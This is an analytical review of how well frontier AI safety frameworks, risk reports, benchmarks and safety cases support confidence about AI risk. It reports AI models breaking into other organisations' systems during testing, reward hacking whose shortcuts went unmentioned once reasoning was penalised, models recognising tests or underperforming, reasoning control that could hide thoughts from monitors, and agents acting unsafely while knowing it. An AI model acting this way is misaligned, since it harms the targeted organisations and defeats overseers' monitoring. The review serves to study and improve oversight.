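Hawkins's 2025 method is meant to correct the faults that Leveson and Haddon-Cave identified. It focuses the safety case on risk and has engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. Hawkins argues that improving the process this way will do more good than inventing more notations and tools. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on established practice and known failures rather than on a comparison of engineers who did and did not use the method.

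Such comparisons are difficult because companies keep most safety cases confidential, serious accidents are rare, and few managers would pay two teams to assess the same system in different ways. Habli and colleagues suggest first observing how engineers use safety cases in practice, then testing rival explanations of what the cases do, including unfavourable ones. They already think that producing a safety case probably at least persuades engineers that safety cases are valuable, because many practitioners speak well of them.

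## What does this evidence predict for frontier AI safety frameworks?

Under a frontier safety framework, company leaders have to judge dangers that have almost no accident record, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Most of their evidence comes from their own staff. Findings from hospitals, forecasting tournaments and the Nimrod inquiry suggest some predictions about these frameworks, though they can't settle whether frameworks make leaders more accurate or only more confident. Events in 2026 allow a rough test of several of these predictions.

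### From a named risk to a decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, follows a typical sequence:

1. The company names the risks it will assess. Anthropic has four: models that help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, models that replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds, models that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and models that automate research.
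2. It sets a capability threshold for each risk.
3. It matches safeguards to the thresholds. For known weapons, these include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.
4. Every three to six months, staff write a risk report on what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Colleagues look for gaps in it.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.

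Some thresholds are hard to apply. Models cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Someone also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February.

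OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In September 2026, the company rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for the first time, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That rating requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

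Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff run early-warning tests for these levels and explicitly decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, an internal body must approve a safety case before broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomed most of the changes but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

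### Features that helped in other fields

Frameworks have some of the features that went with better judgment elsewhere:

| Feature | Evidence from other fields | In frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Tournament forecasters learned their scores quickly and were well calibrated | Mostly missing: a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was low |
| Known right answers | Researchers could check which methods improved diagnoses and forecasts | Missing for overall risk, available for narrower claims about safeguards |
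| Supplied knowledge | Lists that included the right diagnosis made students more accurate | Present: named risks and descriptions of how harm could occur |
| Mechanical combination of scores | Formulas fitted to past results beat expert judgment | Missing: leaders weigh the evidence themselves |
| Duty to seek contrary evidence | Listing reasons for and against each answer reduced overconfidence in a quiz | Partial: Anthropic promises to investigate the case for risk and asks staff to find weaknesses |
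| Independent assessors | Averaging separate analysts' answers reduced errors, but the Nimrod's adviser approved work without reading it | Partial: outside reviews are becoming more common, with limits on what reviewers can publish |

Feedback and known answers matter most, because without them a company can't find out whether its other steps help. Anthropic requires itself to reconsider, in later risk reports, some earlier decisions to use new models inside the company. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

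Anthropic also moved away from fixed rules in 2024, because tests specified in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious. It replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. A formula fitted to past outcomes is not a realistic alternative, because a company that has never seen an AI catastrophe would have to invent the weight given to each factor.

Relying on judgment has problems too. In a February update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

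### Do longer reports make readers surer?

The horse-racing handicappers became more confident when they received more facts, but they did not pick more winners. If risk reports have a similar effect, longer reports will make readers more confident that serious harm is unlikely, even if the decisive evidence stays the same. Researchers could test this by giving some people a full report and others only the decisive part. The prediction would be wrong if those who read the full report gave an equal or higher probability of serious harm.

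Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, would suit such an experiment. It is 186 pages long, and outside reviewers have judged which of its reasons mattered most. One section concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued for eight claims there and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

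Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities comes closest to the reviewers' main reason. It takes up about nine pages, compared with about 29 for the other seven claims. A reader who became much surer while reading those 29 pages could be right about the verdict but overestimate how well the evidence supports it. That mistake would matter once models improve, because limited capability would no longer be a reason for confidence.

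The report also shows how several modest arguments can produce a strong conclusion. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments for this, and rates each one alone as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion could be justified if the arguments are independent. Suppose each argument alone would reduce the probability of such misalignment from 50% to 25%, cutting the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four depended on the same test results, it would stay at 25%.

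Anthropic's own risk ratings don't fit the prediction, because they did not become steadily more reassuring as the company did more analysis. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company rated it very low again in February 2026, then raised the rating to low in August. But the models were also improving, so we can't tell from the ratings how the analysis itself affected anyone's confidence.

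No one can check words such as "low" against events, because a low risk might mean one chance in 50 to the chief executive and one in 10,000 to a journalist. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, makes a broader complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

### Public and private versions

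People who read only the public version of a risk report may be more confident in its conclusion than those who read the private version, because they see fewer of the doubts. Similar probabilities from both groups would be evidence against this, as would public readers becoming more suspicious when they see redactions.

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research fits the prediction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than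 "less than two".

The public statement may have been accurate, but Anthropic's staff were much more uncertain than a reader could tell from it. A reader could easily have concluded that the company was well below the line, when its staff thought they might have crossed it.

Similarly, in the misalignment review, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring of AI systems was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially since outside reviewers have more reason to mention hidden bad news than hidden good news. A fair test would be to sample redacted passages at random and ask readers for a probability before and after they see each one.

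### Access for outside evaluators

Outside review could correct some of these errors, and evaluators gained much more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

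These terms differ greatly from those of the misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

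The evaluators with more access could reach a better-informed judgment, but the public had to take more of it on trust. If readers care more about whether a review took place than how good it was, a lightweight review will reassure them about as much as a thorough one. To test this, researchers could show people the same favourable verdict with different descriptions of the reviewers' access. If people gave much less weight to a review based only on the company's own report, the prediction would be wrong. METR states its terms at the top of each review, which helps readers tell these kinds of review apart, but people who see only a headline won't know the terms.

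Giving evaluators access can also uncover mistakes before they write anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

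Critics doubt that METR can serve as an independent check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its published disagreements with Anthropic show that it does more than approve what it receives.

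### Results near a threshold

The Nimrod's assessors underrated a hazard because they already believed the aircraft was safe. AI companies have a different reason to read unclear results favourably, which is that crossing a threshold can mean delay and expense. We therefore expect companies to judge a model to be below a threshold more often than outsiders do when they see the same evidence. It would count against this prediction if outsiders usually agreed with the company or thought it too cautious.

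In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An earlier METR review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk.

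Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research a week before the date the August report covered. Under the new wording, models don't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had been hard to define. The revision may be a sensible correction, but if a company can redefine a threshold when its models are close to it, outsiders need to check the new definition as well as the result.

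OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against the idea that staff always read unclear results favourably. In early August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, days after internal tests raised the possibility. OpenAI paused work on Astra and gave it that rating a few weeks later.

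OpenAI had recently made the opposite mistake. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's list of risks already included cybersecurity, so the failure came from the capability estimate and not from an omission like a missing branch in a fault tree. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training runs of its most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computing.

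### Promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It then dropped this as a unilateral commitment, reasoning that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case that those models are safe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. OpenAI had made its policy more dependent on competitors in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported.

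A detailed written promise may make outsiders too confident that a company will keep it when doing so goes against the company's interests. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. Both views imply that the original commitments were a poor guide to what Anthropic would do.

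The revised text was not a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do either. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. The policy allows Anthropic to pause whenever it chooses, so it would also have been overconfident to treat the removal of the promise as proof that the company would never pause.

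Researchers could measure how much a promise misleads people by asking readers how likely a company is to delay a model under stated conditions, then waiting to see what happens. If companies kept expensive commitments about as often as readers expected, the prediction would fail. By METR's count, eight of twelve companies' frameworks included conditions for halting development, so a study could follow several companies.

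### The case for frameworks

Most of the criticism above depends on information the companies wrote down because of their frameworks. METR could dispute Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had divided it into separate claims. If an executive had simply announced that a model seemed safe, reviewers would have had much less to examine.

The reports can also contain admissions that make a company look worse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from August, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Reading about those problems would probably make people less confident in Anthropic's models, which suggests that the reporting procedure does more than offer reassurance.

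Naming a risk can also keep a busy company from neglecting it. OpenAI's framework gave staff a reason to check whether Astra had reached a particular level of hacking ability, and set out what they had to do once it had. Staff might have noticed the danger anyway, but because the threshold already existed, they didn't have to invent a standard while the company was waiting to release a valuable model. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on companies' frameworks when writing laws, according to GovAI.

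Frameworks can also produce claims that people can score later. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that would match or beat the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company judged that it had met the goal in October.

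Anthropic judged its own result, and we can't tell from one success whether its confidence was well calibrated. "Moderate confidence" could also mean 50% or 80%. Still, the goal had a deadline and a comparison that could have gone the other way, which the overall risk ratings lack. Anthropic's policy does not require the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer to state a probability of catastrophic harm before or after reading a risk report, so we can't tell from the approvals whether the report made them more confident.

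## Do more AI evaluations give decision-makers better knowledge of risk?

Much of the evidence in a company's risk report comes from evaluation suites. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's strongest models, runs to more than 90 pages and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Leaders can learn more about a model from extra tests only if those tests would catch dangers that the existing ones miss.

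### From a score to a belief about risk

Suppose a company gives a model 200 hacking tasks and it completes 30 of them, a score of 15%. The usual margin of error is about 5 points either way. With 2,000 tasks, it would shrink to less than 2 points. But the company's leaders want to know how likely the model is to help someone do serious damage, and to get from the score to that probability they have to assume that:

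- the tasks resemble the attacks that matter
- the testers got the model to do its best
- the tasks measure hacking ability and not, say, skill at giving answers in the required format
- the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test.

If any of these assumptions is wrong, the margin of error stays exactly the same.

Decision-makers also need to know how bad the damage would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Most tests leave severity out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to a pass-or-fail rate and treated that rate as if it were a calibrated probability. On such a benchmark, two models that each fail 1% of the test get the same score, even if one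 failed by being rude and the other by explaining how to make a weapon.

Many benchmarks don't report how uncertain their results are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The review covered published benchmarks of all kinds, so companies' private tests for dangerous abilities may be better or worse.

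### Choosing tasks and getting the model's best effort

In Bean and colleagues' review, 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning questions chosen because they were easy to get. One example is a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam students take without a calculator. Those questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

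Tests can also be too easy to show how much a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It acknowledges that these scores are the limit of what the tests can measure.

A low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, a task AI researchers call elicitation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an elicitation failure by an AI tester. Epoch AI, a research group, had asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

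The same mistake in the hacking test would make the model look safer than it is. If 22% of attempts ended early and the model would have succeeded on those as often as on the rest, its real success rate would be 19%, not 15%.

Small differences in how testers ask questions can also change how models rank. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings of models with those from an earlier project, HELM. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. The two projects had only three models in common, so both averages are rough.

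### Tests that measure something else

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests meant to measure the same thing ranked the models in a similar order. Tests of capabilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content often did not, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Among the benchmarks they checked for this, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

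In one question from BBQ, a bias test, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to pick who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so a reader may take an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in prejudice.

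Low agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues note that a word like "bias" may cover several problems, each of which should have its own test. Some tests also worked as their designers intended. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 models answered the questions from five safety benchmarks, and the answers to each set were scored with all five benchmarks' methods. Changing the scoring method changed the results more than changing the questions did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning, which depend more on context.

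A bad scoring rule can even reward a model that exercises no judgment. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives:

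F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models on R-Judge and two other tests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent measures whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Higher scores are safer in every column:

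| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | Safe records cleared in R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 4% |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 79% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and second least safe on InjecAgent. Part of its high AgentHarm score may reflect limited capability, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. If so, a more capable version that was equally willing to do harm would score worse.

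Studies like these can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

### Two models that tied

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Epoch AI has directly compared benchmarks with real-world tasks. It combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees.

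*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met those standards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. Anyone who relied on the index would have expected them to do Epoch's work about equally well.

The index may still summarize its benchmarks fairly, but a single number can hide large differences between subjects. In Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

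Epoch's own tasks are also a small sample from one organisation, with 11 in the October round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. A company choosing a model for legal work might learn more from that test than from Epoch's.

Neither result is directly about danger. Models do worse at real office work than at many benchmarks. If they also do worse at real attacks than at test attacks, their test scores will overstate the danger they pose rather than understate it.

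### Ten tests with the same blind spot

Running more tests can make up for unreliable ones, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. The chance that all ten miss is about one in ten million (0.2^10) if they miss for unrelated reasons, but still 20% if they all miss for the same reason.

Real suites probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models can evade every test, perhaps because they recognise tests, and that the remaining misses are independent. The chance that a dangerous model passes everything is then:

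| Number of tests | Independent misses | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 20% |

In the partly shared case, almost all the benefit comes from the first three tests. The other seven make the report longer but should barely change a reader's beliefs.

Now suppose that safe models always pass and that leaders initially see a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. After ten passes, they should lower that estimate to about one in 88 million if the misses are independent, 0.6% if they are partly shared and 2.2% if they are fully shared, even though they would see the same results in all three cases.

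Adding tests makes it more likely that a safe model will fail at least one. If ten independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models will fail at least one test. A company that gets so many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

Nobody has measured how often different safety tests miss the same dangerous model, but many tests appear to overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that three underlying abilities accounted for 77% of the variation in results. Three of the benchmarks mostly measured how strictly a model refuses requests, and a fourth, a test of over-refusal, measured much the same thing in reverse. The eight scores may therefore provide closer to three separate pieces of information than eight.

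Many tests also share a basic design. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 of 40 benchmarks of AI agents' behaviour put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. Sandboxes are a sensible precaution, but a model could pass all 34 benchmarks and still behave badly when its actions have real consequences.

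### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, for instance because the situation is too neat or the people in it are obviously fictional. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. It might also behave as usual, so a result isn't worthless just because the model recognized the test.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical and biological weapons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. How reassuring that is depends on whether the model took the temptation to be real.

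Testers often look for signs of recognition or cheating in a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Google found a reason to be careful with this evidence in one training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent, so openly discussed shortcuts appeared to fall sharply. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

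If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked the words alone would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This is a real example of a shared blind spot. A monitor that detected shortcuts only when the model's output mentioned them would have missed 11% of them at the start and 36% at the end, and ten such monitors would have missed the same ones. Checking the solutions themselves could have caught some of the missed shortcuts.

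The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply to the models people use. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Dangers that evaluations have found

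Google knows about the unmentioned shortcuts only because its researchers compared the model's reasoning with its solutions. That comparison was also an evaluation, and it uncovered bad behaviour that a cruder measure had missed.

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is also harder to dismiss than evidence that it can't. A model might fail a hacking test because of poor elicitation or an odd choice of tasks, or because it held back, but success against a realistic target shows that it has the ability, even if the test has other flaws. Most of the problems described above therefore weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones.

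Alarming results have also changed what companies do, as when OpenAI paused work on Astra. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI designed an evaluation modelled on it to test whether Astra understood what users wanted and limited its behaviour accordingly. That evaluation should help catch the same mistake if it recurs, though the next mistake may be different.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that several independent teams found agents recognising that an action was unsafe and doing it anyway. Telling agents to be safe reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. The agreement between teams makes these findings more believable, although many of the teams tested agents in sandboxes.

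New tests are most useful when they measure something that nobody had checked. Cheng describes one called CoTControl, which measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. It showed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, an ability that could help a model hide incriminating thoughts from a monitor. The test did not exist when Google released the model, and another refusal benchmark would probably not have revealed this ability.

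These cases show that evaluations can find real dangers, but not what proportion of the dangers they find. A danger that every test misses goes unrecorded until it causes harm or someone invents a better test.

### Do readers trust the tests too much?

Flawed tests do not necessarily make people overconfident. In the example with ten tests, a leader who knew that they all shared one blind spot would put the chance that the model was dangerous at 2.2%, which is well calibrated even though the tests are poor. A leader who assumed that the tests were independent would be far too sure that the model was safe. Fixing the blind spot requires better tests, while fixing the second leader's overconfidence requires a better explanation of what the existing tests can show.

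The benchmark studies provide evidence almost entirely about the tests. None asked decision-makers how likely they thought serious harm was before and after seeing scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* warns that people often treat scores as properties of the model rather than as results that depend on how someone ran the test. That is plausible, but its experiment measured models and scoring methods, not people's beliefs.

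Other evidence of misplaced trust is indirect. The horse-racing handicappers became more confident as they received more facts, and decision-makers might react to extra test scores the same way. Companies tend to report only BBQ accuracy, which shows that they consider the number worth publishing, but they may fully understand its limits.

Some people who work with these tests do not take them at face value. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had reviewed another batch of benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed, with too little information to judge four more. OpenAI's leaders paused work on Astra without waiting for a conclusive score.

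OpenAI may have underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face because a test gave a misleadingly low result, because staff read too much into a reasonable result, or because nobody had run the right test. To know which, we would need a record of what staff believed before the break-in and which results they relied on.

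## Do safety cases for AI systems justify the confidence they express?

To draw conclusions about safety from test results, a company needs an argument that connects the tests to the harm it fears. The safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the most explicit public examples.

### An argument in two branches

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company did not try to show that the model's aims were good. It argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm even if its aims were bad. The argument has two branches:

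1. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both statements are true. DeepMind supported the first with published research and a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind tested the second by giving the model 5 tests of stealth, such as covering its tracks, and 11 of situational awareness.

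The abstract of DeepMind's paper calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the main claim in the paper's diagram of the argument is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram's claim leaves no room for doubt. It also covers every kind of severe harm, while the paper argues only about scheming.

### What the reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes an outside review of this case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

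Many of the objections concern what the claim means. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and memory. Finally, they didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or written it as research.

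Such gaps make it impossible to judge whether the stated confidence was right. Suppose the model had caused a $500 million loss through another Google product. DeepMind could have replied that the loss was not severe, or that it had a different deployment in mind.

The reviewers challenged the comparison with employees by pointing to two accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change that nobody had tried to hide.

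Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe by their definition. Both events were also accidents, and a disaster that gets through once in a great many updates doesn't show that an employee could cause one at will. But DeepMind's premise was that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and a single counter-example refutes that. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

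They also found that 9 of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model must notice that it needs to change a configuration file. By their count, the 11 tests amounted to about three independent ones. Suppose a model without situational awareness always fails such tests and a model with it fails each one half the time. A reader who starts out 50% sure that a model lacks situational awareness should be 99.95% sure after it fails 11 independent tests, but only 89% sure after it fails three.

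A model could also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools, or it could do harm without much awareness if its instructions supply the information it needs. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably behave in the ways the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

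DeepMind's published argument did not justify the words "could not", though its conclusion may well have been true. The argument gave only weak support, so it added little to a reader's confidence, and near certainty was justified only for readers who were nearly certain already. Some may have been, because they had other reasons to think that a 2025 model was too limited to scheme successfully.

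The reviewers list 20 defeaters and say DeepMind had already noted 10 of them, including that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight. DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how likely any of them was, so readers cannot check how it still reached "almost certainly".

### Did structure find more than reading did?

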